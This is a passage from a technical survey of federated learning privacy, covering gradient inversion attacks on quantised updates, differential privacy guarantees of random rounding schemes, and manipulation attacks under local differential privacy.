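Some newer defences have been tested only against old attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) tests its randomised quantiser against the 2019 attack, with a client that takes one training step on one example. The reconstructions did not resemble the original at any point in 40 iterations. Training on one example favours the attacker, but the failure of the 2019 attack is weak evidence of protection because much stronger attacks exist.

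### ROG: images from three-bit and one-bit updates

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) built a stronger attack, ROG, in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*. It makes the search easier by using smaller images. Searching over images of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 128 × 128 reduces the number of unknown values in a colour image from 49,152 to 3,072. At each step, ROG enlarges the small image to full size, computes the update that the enlarged image would produce, and adjusts the small image to bring that update closer to the client's.

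This takes about 100 iterations, versus 10,000 or more for a search over full-size images. The result is blurry, so ROG then passes it through a neural network trained to restore degraded photographs. Neither part worked well alone. Searching at full size and then applying the restoration network gave unrecognisable images, even after 20,000 iterations.

In the tests, each client trained for five local epochs on a batch of 16 photographs. An earlier attack, InvertGrad, recovered nothing meaningful under these conditions, even from unrounded updates. ROG recovered images that looked much like the originals, both from unrounded updates and from three-bit updates, whether clients rounded to evenly spaced levels without randomness or used QSGD.

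The search had to change for one-bit signs because the sign function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. A small change to the image therefore usually leaves every sign the same, which gives the search no direction to follow. Yue and colleagues instead applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1, to the update from the made-up image. For example, tanh(0.5) = 0.46 and tanh(3) = 0.995. The search then adjusts the image until the tanh values are close to the client's signs.

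The images recovered from signs had poor contrast because signs carry no magnitudes. After contrast correction, they showed the main object and much of the background. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged only 0.37, where 1 means identical. Yue and colleagues argue that this score understates the leak because altered colours lower it without making the content harder to recognise.

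The experiments favor the attacker in several ways. The server already knows the labels, though earlier methods can often infer them. The three networks are small, and the most detailed results are for LeNet, the smallest. The restoration network was trained on ImageNet, also the source of the clients' photographs. Hospital scans look very different from those photographs, although a curious server might be able to train a restoration network on public scans.

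A restoration network can also add plausible detail that the client's photograph did not contain. A variant of ROG uses an image generator to produce a realistic picture with the same content. For one photograph of a dog, it reproduced the breed, the posture and the dark grass in the background, but not the exact pixels. It failed on complicated scenes with several main objects, and its reconstructions of faces did not reveal who the people were.

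ROG shows that rounding to one bit is not enough to protect images, but its one-bit test kept only the sign of each value. Two-value rounding with a range much wider than the honest values adds far more noise than that. Yue and colleagues conjecture that some attack will always succeed against a scheme without a privacy guarantee, unless the update carries almost no information about the data. The conjecture is too strong if success means recovering a photograph, because a message that carries at most nine bytes of information can't contain one. It is more plausible if recognising a known photograph also counts as success.

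### Training an attack on the client's own rounding

A server that knows how clients round their updates can train a network to reconstruct the clients' images from them, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did in *Learning To Invert*. The server takes images similar to the clients', computes the update that each would produce, and rounds it as a client would. It then trains the network to predict each image from its rounded update. To attack a different rounding scheme, the server only has to repeat the training with that scheme.

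Wu and colleagues compared this attack with two search attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered pixels for clients training LeNet. In the last column, the server saw only the sum of the signs from four clients with one image each.

| Attack | Full precision, one image | Signs, one image | Signs, four images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertGrad (search) | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.265 |
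| Search with an image generator | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.014 means that pixels are typically off by about 0.12, while 0.091 means about 0.30. In the four examples the paper displays for signs, the trained attack recovered recognizable content from every image, whereas the image-generator search did so for only one. Testing only the two search attacks would have made signs look like a good defence.

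This version of LeNet has about 15,000 weights, so a full set of signs takes up less than 1,900 bytes, while a single uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072. The attack could still recover the content because natural images are predictable and the trained network supplies much of what the signs leave out.

In some tests, gradient signs leaked more than full-precision gradients, even though signs discard the magnitudes. When the clients trained a larger image classifier, ResNet20, the trained attack's reconstruction error was 0.013 with signs and 0.018 with full-precision gradients. Against the language model BERT, the same attack recovered 64% of the words from signs and 62% from full-precision gradients. An older search attack, TAG, recovered 100% of the words from a small language model's signs and 74% from its full-precision gradients. Wu and colleagues think the distance measure TAG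 used for signs happened to suit the task better.

The server needs suitable training data, but not much. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 images worked almost as well as 50,000. Plain training failed when the server had images only from classes that the clients did not use. Adding artificial images with similar statistics reduced the error with signs to 0.036, still well below that of the search attacks. The largest batches in these experiments were four images or one piece of text, and larger batches would make the network harder to train.

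### Larger models and text

Recent attacks on language models instead exploit the gradients of attention layers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long vector, and the gradients of its attention layers are combinations of these vectors. If a batch contains fewer tokens than each vector has coordinates, the server can use the gradients to work out which vectors the client could have used.

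The DAGER attack checks whether each token in the vocabulary has a vector that fits the gradient almost exactly. It recovers text very accurately from full-precision gradients, but even slight rounding makes the correct tokens fail the test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a search for the vectors that fit best across several layers.

The next table shows the percentage of words recovered from Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion weights, and from the smaller EmbeddingGemma. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap regardless of order. Each batch held four texts.

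| Model and attack | 32-bit gradients | 16-bit gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, TIGER | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma, TIGER | 72.2 | 65.5 |

DAGER recovered nothing from the 16-bit gradients. A defender who had tested only DAGER would have concluded that 16-bit rounding protects text.

These results do not cover one-bit updates, and Kalikman and colleagues leave the effect of compression to future work. Reducing gradients to their signs would usually destroy their exact relationship to token vectors, though an approximate one might remain. The best evidence on one-bit text updates still comes from Wu and colleagues, whose BERT model had about 86 million trainable weights.

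Clients often adapt a large model through low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This makes their updates much smaller, but *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images from such updates to vision transformers. Limiting the gradient's norm did not stop the attack, while strong Gaussian noise substantially reduced what it recovered. This fits the earlier distinction between capping an update's size and adding randomness.

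Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested quantised gradients in *ARES* against a more powerful attacker. Their server changes the model's weights before sending it out, so that different training examples activate different neurons and leave separate traces in the gradient. On batches of 32 ImageNet photographs with quantised gradients, the attack recovered better images than the strongest earlier attack, and image quality rose with the number of bits. A server that follows the protocol could not change the weights this way, so the result is stronger evidence about malicious servers than about curious ones.

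### Batch size, local steps and repeated rounds

A client's update combines the effects of all its training examples, so individual examples are harder to reconstruct from larger batches. The original attack by Zhu and colleagues worked with at most eight images at a time. Rounding makes larger batches harder still, because its errors can hide each example's small contribution. Random noise had this effect on TIGER, which recovered a smaller share of words from slightly noisy Gemma-3-4B gradients as the number of 16-token texts in the batch grew.

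| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise with standard deviation 0.00005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.8 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 39.7 |

Large batches are becoming less of an obstacle to reconstruction when updates are not rounded. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, all four attacks that left the model unchanged failed on batches of 256. A few months later, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from a single round, without altering the model. Their method solves for the images exactly instead of searching for an approximate match. Rounding might disrupt this method as it disrupted DAGER, so the result may not carry over to low-bit updates.

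Local steps also make reconstruction harder because the server does not see the client's intermediate models, though it can estimate them. Gong and colleagues divide the update by the step size and the number of local epochs to get an average gradient, then assume that the model moved in a straight line. This works best when the model changes little during local training. ROG's success after five local epochs shows that a few passes over a small dataset do not hide the images, but it is weak evidence about a client that takes hundreds of steps on thousands of examples.

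Over many rounds, the server collects several messages about the same data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds among the settings that attacks now cover. This leakage is particularly relevant to random rounding. The client makes new random choices each time, so its rounding errors average out over rounds, just as the errors of different clients average out within one round.

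In practice, the client's unrounded update changes from round to round as the model changes. But the server knows each model it sent out, so it can look for one set of images that fits all the messages. A message with r = 0.1 carries at most 900 bytes of information, as the earlier capacity table shows, so a hundred such messages could carry 90,000 bytes, enough for 29 uncompressed CIFAR-10 pictures. A phone that takes part once is therefore much less exposed than a hospital that takes part in every round.

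Error feedback can increase this exposure, because later messages restore what rounding removed from earlier ones. In the earlier example, the server could not recover the client's update of (1.0, 0.2) from any single message, but from the second round on, it could do so by averaging two consecutive messages.

### Hiding the model from an eavesdropper

Quantisation can also protect the trained model from an outsider who tries to reconstruct it from intercepted messages. Chakrabarti and Maity (2026) studied this in *Securing Model Weights Against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Federated Learning Using Quantization*. Their defence combines low-bit rounding with a clipping limit that changes during training.

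In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 1,000 clients, the eavesdropper's copy of the model did little better than random guessing. The real model stayed within 4% of the accuracy it reached without quantisation. Chakrabarti and Maity also prove that the eavesdropper's error never disappears, whether the messages contain whole models or only changes to them.

This does not protect clients' data from a curious server. The server already has the model and uses it to test possible reconstructions, whereas the eavesdropper is still trying to obtain it.

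## When does random rounding satisfy differential privacy?

The attacks in the previous section show what particular methods can recover from a rounded update, whereas differential privacy would limit what any attack can recover. Two-value rounding is random, as differential privacy requires, but its plain form still doesn't satisfy the definition. A client can fix this by rounding over a wider range than its values need, which adds little error when the update is a single number but a great deal when it contains a million.

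### Why plain rounding fails

Xiang and Su prove that the two-value scheme of Jin and colleagues does not satisfy local differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε. For example, suppose a client sends one coordinate x with a range of B = 0.01. A client with x = +0.01 never sends −0.01, but a client with any smaller value sometimes does. A server that receives −0.01 can therefore rule out x = +0.01.

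Most coordinates are far from the ends of the range. If every x lay within ±0.001, the chance of sending +0.01 would always be between 0.45 and 0.55, which gives an ε of 0.2. But the guarantee has to cover any update the client could hold, and a client with an unusual update may need it most. To get this smaller ε, the client therefore has to clip every coordinate to ±0.001 before rounding.

Adding levels weakens privacy further. With four bits and the same B, a value of 0.001 is rounded to 0.00067 or 0.002, and a value of 0.005 to 0.0047 or 0.006. The two have no outputs in common, so anyone who sees a single message can tell them apart. *QMGeo* (Wang and Gursoy, 2023) makes this argument for schemes with more than three levels. Three levels (−B, 0 and +B) also fail, because a client with x = B/2 never sends −B.

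### Widening the range

Suppose the client still clips x to [−B, B] but rounds it to −(B + β) or +(B + β). It sends the positive value with probability

(B + β + x) / (2B + 2β),

and the mean of its message is still x. A client with x = +B now sends the negative value with probability β/(2B + 2β), and one with x = −B sends it with probability (2B + β)/(2B + 2β). No other pair of inputs gives a larger ratio, so each coordinate satisfies differential privacy with

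ε = ln((2B + β)/β).

This is the guarantee that Xiang and Su prove for one coordinate. Solving for β gives β = 2B/(e^ε − 1).

| ε per coordinate | β | Chance that x = +B comes out negative | Noise variance at x = 0, relative to β = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.014B | 0.7% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.16B | 27% | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 19B | 47.5% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 199B | 49.75% | 40,000 |

The last column also shows how many times more clients the server needs to keep the average equally accurate. In Xiang and Su's experiments, training got worse as β increased. A wider range also lets a malicious client send larger values.

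### Adding up coordinates and rounds

A server sees all of a client's coordinates, and the simplest accounting rule adds their ε values. With ε = 1 per coordinate, an update with a million coordinates has an ε of one million, which is no protection. Xiang and Su used β = B in some experiments, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per coordinate. Their theorem multiplies this by the number of coordinates. Taking part in 1,000 rounds then multiplies a client's total by another 1,000.

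For a whole update of a million coordinates to reach ε = 1 under this rule, each coordinate can have an ε of only 0.000001. With B = 0.01, β must then be about 20,000. If honest values are 0.001, as in the earlier examples, it takes 400 trillion clients to reduce the noise in the average to the size of an honest value.

The rule assumes that every coordinate can differ as much as possible at once. For two values x and x′ of a coordinate, the ratio of probabilities is at most 1 + |x − x′|/β, so its logarithm is at most |x − x′|/β. Summing the logarithms over all coordinates gives an ε of at most the total absolute difference between the two updates, divided by β. Xiang and Su's refined bound of 1/β is the case where that total is 1. In the example, the absolute values of an honest update sum to 1,000. If clients also clip this sum to 1,000, the total difference between two updates is at most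 2,000, so β = 2,000 is enough for ε = 1.

Random sampling also helps, but only if ε is already small. If each message uses a random fraction *p* of the client's data, ε for one record falls to ln(1 + *p*(e^ε − 1)). *Communication Efficient Private Federated Learning Using Dithering* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2023) applies this formula. With *p* = 1%, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, but an ε of 1,000 falls only to about 995. Wang and Gursoy instead multiply the summed ε by *p*, which is roughly right when the sum is small but gives a far too low ε when it is large.

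### Rényi and Gaussian accounting

Adding ε values also assumes that every coordinate of the message is more likely under the same update. In a random message, some coordinates are more likely under one update and some under the other. Suppose each of a million coordinates has ε = 0.0001, so that the ε values add up to 100. The logarithm of the probability ratio is +0.0001 for, on average, slightly more than half of the coordinates and −0.0001 for the rest. Its total has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A total near 100 is possible, but so unlikely that a tiny δ can cover it.

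Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, makes this precise. In place of the largest probability ratio, it limits a kind of average, the Rényi divergence of order α between the message distributions *P* and *Q* under two datasets:

D_α(*P*‖*Q*) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_*Q*[(*P*/*Q*)^α].

The expectation is over messages drawn from *Q*. A larger α gives more weight to rare, revealing messages, and as α goes to infinity the divergence becomes the ordinary ε. For any fixed α, divergences add across coordinates and rounds. A total of D_α then implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any choice of α and δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and the best α, the million coordinates above have an ε of about 0.53 instead of 100.

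Now take widened two-value rounding with total range R = B + β, where R is much larger than the values themselves. Its divergence is close to

α‖x − x′‖² / (2R²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two updates. Gaussian noise with standard deviation R has exactly this divergence. Rounding with a wide range also has a standard deviation close to R, so it gives nearly the same privacy as Gaussian noise for nearly the same loss of accuracy, while sending one bit per coordinate.

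Gaussian differential privacy describes the same loss with one number, μ. A mechanism satisfies it if telling two datasets apart from the output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. The combined μ of several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. For wide-range rounding of many coordinates, μ is approximately ‖x − x′‖/R. TernaryVote, a three-value voting scheme, uses closely related accounting.

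The next table applies these methods to one round with a million coordinates and ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶ in the last three rows. Every client clips each coordinate to ±0.01. The last column shows how many clients are needed to reduce the noise in the average to 0.001, the size of an honest client's value.

| Accounting | Additional clipping | Range R | Clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of ε | none | 20,000 | 400 trillion |
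| Sum of ε | absolute values sum to at most 1,000 | 2,000 | 4 trillion |
| Rényi | none | 107 | 11 billion |
| Rényi | norm at most 1 | 10.7 | 110 million |
| Gaussian | norm at most 1 | 8.4 | 71 million |

With a fixed limit on each coordinate, the largest Euclidean distance between two updates grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The range must grow at the same rate, whereas under simple addition it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. The range also grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 1,000 rounds need a range about 32 times as wide instead of 1,000 times. Even so, no group of hospitals could supply 71 million clients in one round, and a server usually selects only a few thousand phones.

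### The Poisson binomial mechanism

The requirement falls sharply if the server sees only the sum of the clients' messages, because each client's noise then helps to hide the others. In the last row of the table, about 8,400 clients, each with a range of about 0.09, would be enough. *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (2022) builds on this idea, using secure aggregation to hide the individual messages.

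Each client clips its value x to [−c, c], flips a coin *m* times with probability ½ + θx/c of heads, and sends the number of heads. The server receives the total for all clients, subtracts half the total number of flips and rescales the result to get an unbiased estimate of the average. With one flip per client, this is the same as rounding to one of two values, ±c/(2θ). More flips reduce the noise but reveal more about each client's value. The method is named after the Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads among coins with different biases.

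Suppose θ = 0.25 and *m* = 15. The probability of heads then lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and a message has 16 possible values. If the server could see one client's message, the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the two extreme inputs would be 12.7. For the sum of 40 clients' messages, the divergence is about 0.5.

Earlier schemes rounded each value and then added integer noise. Secure aggregation works with numbers in a fixed range, so large sums wrap around, which biased the estimates. A count of heads has a known maximum, so the server can choose a range that never wraps. The paper proves that the mechanism matches continuous Gaussian noise in its trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and uses much less bandwidth when the privacy requirement is strict.

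### Dropping levels at random

Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, make rounding to many levels private without counting coin flips or adding separate noise. Their Randomized Quantization Mechanism (RQM) treats each coordinate as follows:

1. The client clips x to [−c, c], widens the range to ±(c + Δ), and places *m* evenly spaced levels across it.
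2. It always keeps the two outermost levels. It keeps each of the others with probability *q* and drops the rest.
3. It finds the nearest remaining level on each side of x and rounds to one of these two at random, with the usual probabilities.

If c = Δ = 0.01, *m* = 16 and x = 0.001, the levels run from −0.02 to +0.02 in steps of 0.0027. Suppose the nearest levels the client keeps on either side of x are −0.004 and +0.0067. It sends the upper one with probability 0.47, so its message averages 0.001. In another round, it keeps different levels. The server only needs to know which level the client sent, not which ones it dropped.

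The mechanism may randomly drop every level between x and a distant level, so any input can produce any output. The range must still be widened, because if Δ were zero, a client with x = c would always send the top level, as in plain rounding.

Youn and colleagues prove that ε for one coordinate is at most

ln(2(1 − *q*)²(1 + c/Δ)) + *m* · ln(1/(1 − *q*)).

With *m* = 16, *q* = 0.42 and Δ = c, their main setting, the bound is 9.0. This is loose, since the worst case under their formula for the output probabilities is about 5.5, which means that a message can be up to 240 times as likely under one value as under another. That is still weak protection for a single coordinate, before adding up the others. The bound also grows with the number of levels, reaching 140 at 256 levels and the same *q*, so a client that wants finer levels has to drop more of them.

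At the same number of levels, the Poisson binomial mechanism with θ = 0.25 has an ε of 15 × ln 3, or about 16.5, for a single message. The two mechanisms add similar amounts of noise, with a variance at x = 0 of about 0.24c² for RQM and 0.27c² for the Poisson binomial mechanism. Youn and colleagues compared them by training a classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. RQM had higher accuracy and a lower Rényi divergence in all three settings, but its accuracy never matched that of training with clipping alone and no privacy.

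RQM's privacy advantage is greatest when an observer sees one client's message. As more clients enter a sum, the two mechanisms' divergences become more similar. Youn and colleagues computed these divergences for one coordinate at a time and left a theory of whole updates and many clients to future work. Their comparison therefore shows which mechanism is better, but doesn't give the total ε for the trained classifier.

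### Guarantees that miss some inputs

Wang and Gursoy's own scheme, QMGeo, is also designed to make every level a possible output. The client first picks one side of x with the ordinary rounding probabilities. It then moves outward from x, stopping at each level with probability *p*. For eight levels and *p* = 0.5, their formula gives an ε of 4.8 per coordinate.

Ordinary rounding never picks the far side when x is exactly at an allowed value, so a client with x = +B always sends +B. The QMGeo derivation gives both sides a probability of one half in the worst case, but QMGeo as defined has the same gap as plain rounding. Widening the range would not close the gap, because a client whose value falls exactly on a middle level never sends a higher one. Giving each side some minimum probability would fix this but add bias.

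*Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* instead sets the rounding probabilities from the privacy target. The client sends the nearer of the two neighbouring levels with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the farther one otherwise. These probabilities minimise the rounding error while keeping each level at most e^ε times as likely as the other.

The proof covers only pairs of inputs that lie between the same two levels. With four bits, values of 0.001 and 0.005 have no outputs in common, so the guarantee fails for them. Even at ε = 0, where a message should reveal nothing about x, the server can still determine x to within 0.0013 when B = 0.01.

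With one bit, all inputs share the same two levels and the guarantee holds. The message is a noisy version of the value's sign. For B = 0.01 and ε = 1 per coordinate, every positive value is sent as positive 73% of the time, so the messages for 0.001 and 0.009 both average 0.0046. The paper multiplies ε by the number of coordinates, so a million coordinates again give a total ε of a million.

### Guarantees with ε = 0

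Some schemes set ε to zero and measure privacy loss by δ alone. The probability of any event can then differ by at most δ between the two datasets. Plain rounding can satisfy this without widening. In two-value rounding, the probability of +B differs between x and x′ by |x − x′|/(2B), which is δ for that coordinate. With B = 0.01, changing x from −0.001 to +0.001 gives δ = 0.1. Changing x from −B to +B gives δ = 1, which provides no protection.

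A small δ with ε = 0 is a strong guarantee. An observer who starts with even odds and guesses which of two datasets a client holds is right at most (1 + δ)/2 of the time, or 55% for δ = 0.1. But a server that published each client's whole dataset with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the same guarantee. With a million clients, it would expose about 100,000 datasets. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz note that δ must approach zero for strong privacy, and they use 10⁻⁶ in their experiments.

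*Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (Zhang, Kui and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this form that lasts for any number of rounds. Participants exchange rounded models directly with their neighbours, without a server, while new data keep arriving. Each participant randomly rounds every number to an adjacent multiple of a step size, which shrinks as training goes on.

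If two inputs differ by less than one rounding step, δ for a round is at most their difference divided by the step. Each participant trains on the average over all its data so far, so the influence of one example shrinks over time. Zhang and colleagues reduce the step more slowly than this influence shrinks, which keeps the sum of all the δ values finite. They report that an earlier scheme, which rounds to three levels, reaches δ = 1 as the number of rounds grows.

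The theorem requires an initial step large enough to keep the total δ at or below 1, but a bound of 1 guarantees no privacy. The total is inversely proportional to the initial step, so a participant that just meets the requirement would need a step a million times larger to bring its bound down to 10⁻⁶. By the convergence theorem, the initial step doesn't affect the long-run rate of learning, but rounding errors of that size would overwhelm the updates in the early rounds.

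In experiments with five participants, accuracy stayed close to that of training without rounding. An attack based on Zhu and colleagues' 2019 method recovered no recognisable digits. In a test on brain recordings from nine people, a classifier identified the person from reconstructed signals 74.3% of the time without the defence and 14.5% with it. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time. These results against one early attack are encouraging and don't depend on the theorem.

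### Choosing the distribution of the rounding error

The error of ordinary random rounding depends on x, which complicates the privacy analysis. With *subtractive dithering*, the client and the server share a random number U, drawn uniformly from within half a step of zero. The client adds U to x and rounds the sum to the nearest level, and the server subtracts U from the result. The error is then equally likely to be anywhere within half a step of zero, whatever x is. For example, with a step of 0.01, x = 0.001 and U = 0.0045, the client rounds 0.0055 to 0.01, and the server subtracts 0.0045 to get 0.0055.

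Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz make the rounding error Gaussian by drawing the step size at random as well. They set it to 2σ√V, where V follows a particular gamma distribution. To anyone who doesn't know V and U, the error is then exactly Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The rounding error serves as the privacy noise, so the client doesn't need to add separate noise.

The table compares their method with full-precision updates plus the same amount of Gaussian noise, at δ = 10⁻⁶. The numbers are percentage accuracies.

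| Dataset | ε | Dithering | Full precision plus noise | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.45 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 98.9 |
| EMNIST | 0.95 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.03 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 81.0 |

The privacy noise lowered performance by 7 to 30 points, and rounding lowered it only slightly more. The messages used roughly 5 to 12 bits per coordinate. The privacy guarantee at these ε values covers one training example, not all of a client's data.

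*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (Shiu and Ling, 2026) extends the idea to rounding several coordinates together. The client keeps drawing new dithers until the error falls inside a chosen region, and varying that region at random produces Gaussian, Laplace or other noise. Laplace noise allows a guarantee with δ = 0. Shiu and Ling also prove convergence for heterogeneous data, and their mechanism had 0.8–1.1% higher accuracy than several common baselines.

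Neither method protects clients from a curious server, because the server needs the dither to decode the message. In the example, the server can use the step of 0.01 to place x between 0.0005 and 0.0105. When the random step is small, it can recover x almost exactly. Both papers assume a trusted server, and their guarantees hold against other clients and anyone who later obtains the trained model.

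### Rounding after adding noise

A client can also add Gaussian noise first and then round the result. Any further processing that doesn't use the data again preserves differential privacy, so rounding cannot weaken the guarantee that the noise provides. *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this to correct earlier studies, which had concluded that quantisation harms privacy. Those studies had analysed the process as if the client rounded before adding noise, so that rounding errors made two clients' updates differ more.

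Kang and colleagues calculated how much privacy rounding adds. Suppose a client clips one number to [−0.5, 0.5], adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, clips the result to [−1, 1], and randomly rounds it to −1 or +1. Before rounding, the Rényi divergence between the two extreme inputs is 0.5 as α approaches 1. After rounding, it is 0.23. The rounded message also satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε = 0.69 and δ = 0. Gaussian noise alone cannot achieve δ = 0, because an extreme noisy value can be arbitrarily more likely under one input than under the other. More levels reveal more of the noisy value, and Kang and colleagues prove that their bound on ε rises with the number of levels.

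They checked this with LiRA, a membership inference attack. The attacker trains many models without the record in question and notes the range of their errors on it. If the target model's error on the record doesn't fit that range, the attacker concludes the record was in the training data. The attack became less successful as the clients used fewer bits.

This agrees with the theory, but there is another possible explanation. LiRA exploits the way models fit their training data more closely than other data. Coarse rounding adds error to every update, so the model may learn less from its training data, which would make the attack less effective even if the individual messages were no more private. A fairer test would compare coarse rounding with finer rounding plus extra noise, at equal accuracy.

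## Does the randomness that protects privacy give a malicious client more influence?

Under local differential privacy, an honest client's message depends only weakly on its data. To estimate the average without bias, the server has to scale up all messages, including the attackers', by the same factor. A trusted server that adds the noise itself avoids this problem, and differential privacy then limits the damage a few attackers can do.

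### Scaling up the attacker's message

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, use randomised response, an old survey method, to explain the problem. Suppose each phone reports its owner's true yes-or-no answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives an ε of 0.1. If the share of owners whose true answer is yes rises from 50% to 60%, the share of yes reports rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The server therefore has to count an extra half a percentage point of yes reports as ten extra points of true yes answers.

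An attacker who controls 1% of the phones and always sends yes raises the share of yes reports by half a point. After correcting for the randomisation, the server estimates 60% instead of 50%. If the attacker lied about the answers but let the phones randomise them, the estimate would be 50.5%.

Two-value rounding applies the scaling by widening the range from B to B(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table continues the example with B = 0.01 and an honest value of 0.001 (r = 0.1), in which attackers had to make up 9.1% of clients to cancel the honest average.

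| ε per coordinate | Values sent | Attackers needed to cancel the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no privacy | ±0.01 | 9.1% |
| 5 | ±0.0101 | 9.0% |
| 1 | ±0.0216 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | ±0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | ±2 | 0.05% |

With ε = 0.1 and 100 clients, one attacker that always sends −0.2 contributes −0.002 to the average, while the 99 honest clients together contribute about +0.001. Protecting a whole update requires an even wider range of values. In the previous section, a million coordinates with a total ε of 1 needed values of about ±8.4, which are large enough for one attacker to cancel 8,400 honest clients.

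Honest clients' noise also grows with the range, which hides the attack for a while. With n clients, about √n attackers can shift the average by its standard deviation in a single round, whatever ε is. For 10,000 clients, that means 100 attackers. But the attackers' shift accumulates over rounds faster than the noise does, so ten attackers are enough over 100 rounds.

Stronger privacy gives more influence only to attackers that choose their own messages. A client that invents its data but randomises honestly contributes at most B/n on average at any ε. Cheu and colleagues therefore suggest enforcing correct randomisation where manipulation is a concern. One way is software attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running.

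### Limits on every locally private protocol

Cheu and colleagues prove that no way of combining the messages can remove this weakness if each client sends its message without seeing anyone else's. Any ε-private message about one bit can be produced by applying randomised response to the bit and then processing the result, so an attack on randomised response works on every such protocol.

The attack picks *f* clients at random and has them all send +1. Suppose the true values are +1 and −1 in equal numbers on average. The attacked messages then look much like those of an honest population whose mean is

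(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · (*f*/n + √(2 ln 6/n)).

The server cannot reliably tell the two cases apart, so in at least one of them its estimate is off by at least half this amount with probability at least 1/78. The theorem applies when there are at least 931 clients and at most an eighth of them are malicious. The probability is small, but the error grows with *f*/(εn) when ε is small, as in the survey example.

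The first factor in the formula is also the factor by which two-value rounding widens its range. For a single number, two-value rounding is therefore about as resistant to manipulation as a locally private method can be. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other common methods. For inputs between −1 and 1 and ε = 1, the largest magnitude a client can send is 2.2 with two-value rounding and 4.1 with the "piecewise" mechanism. Laplace noise has no maximum, so an attacker can send any number.

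Attackers gain more when the server wants to learn a distribution, such as how often people type each of *d* words. Cheu and colleagues prove that *f* attackers among *n* users can distort the estimated frequencies by about (*f*/*n*) · √*d*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, roughly 1% of users can make the result useless. If those users followed the protocol and lied only about their words, they could distort it by only about 1%.

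### One bit for a whole update

The theory is kinder to gradients. If every update has norm at most 1, the best protocols limit the attackers' effect to about *f*/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor, however many coordinates there are. Cheu and colleagues analyse one that comes this close to the lower bound:

1. The server and client use public randomness to draw a random direction, different for each client.
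2. The client checks whether its update points towards that direction or away from it, and sends the answer as one bit, using randomised response.
3. The server adds or subtracts the direction accordingly, scales the result up and averages over clients.

An attacker can choose only the sign of a randomly assigned direction. In a model with many coordinates, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the attackers' messages mostly don't reinforce one another. With two-value rounding, however, all attackers can send the same million values.

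Suppose all honest clients hold the same update, with norm 1 and a million coordinates of 0.001, and each client's message has a total ε of 1. To cancel the honest average, attackers need to make up 32% of clients under the one-bit protocol, but only 0.012% under two-value rounding with values of ±8.4. The one-bit protocol is also more accurate here, needing about 7 million clients instead of 71 million to reduce the noise to the size of the update. But it does much less to protect a single coordinate, since attackers who focus entirely on reversing one weight need to make up only about 0.05% of clients.

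The public randomness is essential to limiting attackers' influence. Cheu and colleagues describe a version for word frequencies in which each client draws its own random vector and sends the result. The server's estimate is just as accurate if everyone is honest, but attackers can all send the same vector, which increases the distortion by a factor of about √*d*.

### Fewer bits can help attackers too

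Limiting the number of bits can have a similar effect even when nothing is done to protect privacy. *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) considers clients that each hold one of *d* possible values and send *b* bits about it. The attacker sees every message and then rewrites a share α of them. The server estimates how common each value is.

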